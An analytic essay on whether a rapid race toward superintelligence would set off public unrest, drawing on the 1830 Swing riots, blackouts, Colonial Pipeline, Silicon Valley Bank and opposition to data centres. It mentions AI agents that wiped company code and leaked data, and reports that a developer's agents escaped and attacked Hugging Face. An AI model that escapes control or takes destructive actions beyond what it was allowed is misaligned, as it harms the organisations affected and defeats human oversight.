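Graduates may blame AI even where it isn't responsible. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Yet it also reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms, which found that entry-level staff grew by 12% at the heaviest spenders on AI in the two years after they adopted it. Growing firms may buy more of everything, so this doesn't show that AI creates junior jobs. But someone who believes he lost his career to AI has a reason to be angry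 with AI companies, even if he is wrong.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The best evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from the Swing riots in the English countryside. Farm labourers used to earn up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain with flails to separate it from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830, labourers burned barns, smashed machines and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents.

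Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate the machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine. So Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow in Britain on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. These parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830, but they had fewer riots once the machines had spread. By this method, each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots between 1830 and 1832.

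The true effect of a single machine was probably much smaller. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them, or 11%. If advertisements and surveys missed machines at a similar rate everywhere, there were about nine machines for every one recorded, and each caused about 0.7 riots. That is still a large effect compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

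A modest rise in unemployment accompanied this violence, with winter rates of 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work, and stronger where landowners had fenced off the common land. A national unemployment rate of 4% may therefore offer little reassurance if the losses fall on people with no other way to earn a living. According to the American Economic Association, Voth concludes that governments need to support the people who lose out.

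England had other troubles in 1830, including a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. The machines had also been spreading quickly for about twenty years before the riots began. The riots didn't bring down the government, and landowners kept their land. The army suppressed the riots, judges sentenced 252 people to death, and the authorities executed 19 of them. In 1832 Parliament extended the vote to more men.

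Displaced workers could once look for jobs in a nearby factory town, but if AI takes over office work in every city at once, people who lose their jobs may have no similar place to go. They would be scattered among many employers, though, which would make it harder to organise. They also couldn't smash the software that replaced them, although they could more easily find a data centre to target.

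The spring of 2020 shows what support can do when jobs disappear quickly. American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April as the pandemic closed businesses. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and the mass protests that summer were about police violence, not jobs. But nearly four fifths of the people unemployed in April were on temporary layoff and expected to be called back. People whose work AI had taken over would not expect that, and might want a promise of income for life.

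### Accidents and attacks that keep happening

AI accidents could disrupt people's lives long before superintelligence exists. In a July RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging incidents will become a permanent condition. He builds on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied systems so complicated that nobody can foresee how small failures will combine, and so tightly connected that a failure spreads before anyone can respond. Perrow thought some accidents in these systems were inevitable, however good the safety devices. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems.

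AI agents have wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information and disrupted online services. Only one in five firms in a survey that Jackson cites had mature rules for governing agents. He expects each future incident to cost millions to billions of dollars and fall well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out much of the benefit of AI. His examples are good evidence that accidents will continue, but they don't show how people would react to a bad year of them.

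Past power cuts give some idea of how the public might react to an AI accident. When New York lost electricity on a hot night in July 1977, crowds looted or damaged about 1,600 shops, and police arrested more than 3,000 people. When the city lost power again in August 2003, along with much of the north-eastern United States, most people walked home and waited. In 1977 the city was close to bankruptcy, had laid off thousands of police officers and had high unemployment. An AI accident might likewise disrupt public order most where many people had already lost their jobs to AI.

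Fear can also make a small failure worse. In May 2021 criminal hackers broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the American east coast's fuel, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and within days thousands of petrol stations ran out. The pipeline restarted after five days, and the panic soon ended. If a new attack came every month, people might get better at coping, keep more food and cash at home, and accept tougher policing. They might also stop believing official reassurances. A government could use either reaction to justify emergency powers.

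### Fear of superintelligence

Many people dislike the direction AI is taking, but few have done much about it. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. These polls show widespread unease, but they don't measure whether people would act on it.

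Most protest against AI has been lawful, though police arrested members of the group Stop AI for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices in 2024 and 2025. On November 21, 2026, campaigners held a March Against AI Extinction in London, but Common Dreams doesn't give the size of the crowd. A march can be enormous without threatening order or changing policy. Police estimated that at least 750,000 people marched through London against the Iraq war in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion five weeks later.

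Local opposition to data centres has had more effect. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks it, found that opponents helped to block $18 billion of American projects and delay $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, not about superintelligence. They used planning meetings, lawsuits and local elections, so their success is a sign that institutions still work. Senator Bernie Sanders now wants the new Democratic majority in Congress to pass a national moratorium on data centres, which would turn hundreds of local disputes into one about AI itself.

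There have also been a few threats and attacks. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat from a man who had been involved with a protest group. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in the city, and somebody fired more than a dozen shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre and left a note reading "No data centers". Nobody was hurt. By comparison, English labourers attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. But a handful of violent people could make developers more secretive, which would make it harder for outsiders to notice a final sprint to superintelligence.

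A financial panic could do far more damage than a protest march. Silicon Valley Bank announced a large loss on the evening of March 8, 2023, and the next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The government closed the bank on the 10th and guaranteed all its deposits on the 12th, which calmed customers of other banks. A similar guarantee might not reassure people who feared that an AI could empty their accounts or that money would soon be worthless.

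Warnings alone haven't set off anything like this. When Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, Sanders called it "scary stuff". Twelve days later, according to the Los Angeles Times, bond traders were reacting to the latest jobs figures and wondering how far the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates. People have heard such warnings for years, and most have no obvious way to act on them. A visible event, such as a long payment system outage that officials blamed on AI, would be much more likely to start a run.

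### Whether a fast sprint would be a quiet one

Unrest over jobs usually takes years to build, so a very short interval between near-AGI and superintelligence might end before such unrest began, but panic can build much faster.

| What came first | What people did | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshing machines spread faster after 1810 | Swing riots, from August 1830 | About 20 years |
| The financial crisis of September 2008 | Occupy Wall Street protests, from September 2011 | 3 years |
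| Colonial Pipeline shuts down, May 2021 | Panic buying of petrol | A few days |
| Silicon Valley Bank announces a loss, March 2023 | Customers withdraw $42 billion | 1 day |
| New York's power fails, July 1977 | Looting | Hours |

A sprint could protect jobs for a while. If a developer stopped selling its best model and used its computers for research, other companies would have weaker AI and would replace fewer workers. They would also have fewer powerful agents that could cause accidents, though the developer's own agents might escape, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. Most firms are adopting AI slowly anyway, so a nine-month sprint could pass with unemployment near 4% and little public unrest.

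This is a strong argument about unrest over jobs, but the delay could be shorter if companies stop hiring because they expect better AI. The Straits Times reports that American firms are already leaving vacancies unfilled partly because of uncertainty, some of it about AI.

The argument is much weaker when applied to fear. A sprint stays quiet only while the public doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it. If an employee leaked proof that a company was weeks from superintelligence, or a rival state threatened to bomb its data centres, people could empty shops and bank accounts within a day. A government that hadn't prepared the public would have to calm people while dealing with the threat itself. The fastest sprint could therefore be the quietest at home for months and then end in a sudden panic. If the secret held, voters would stay calm because they didn't know anyone was making such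 a decision for them.

An interval of five or ten years would be long enough for unemployment to grow and for protesters to organise. A government that imposed a long pause would face the same problem if companies kept replacing workers with the AI they already had. But the government would also have time to raise benefits, as Congress did in 2020, and angry voters would have time to vote it out. In November 2026 frustration with the cost of living helped the Democrats win back both houses of Congress.
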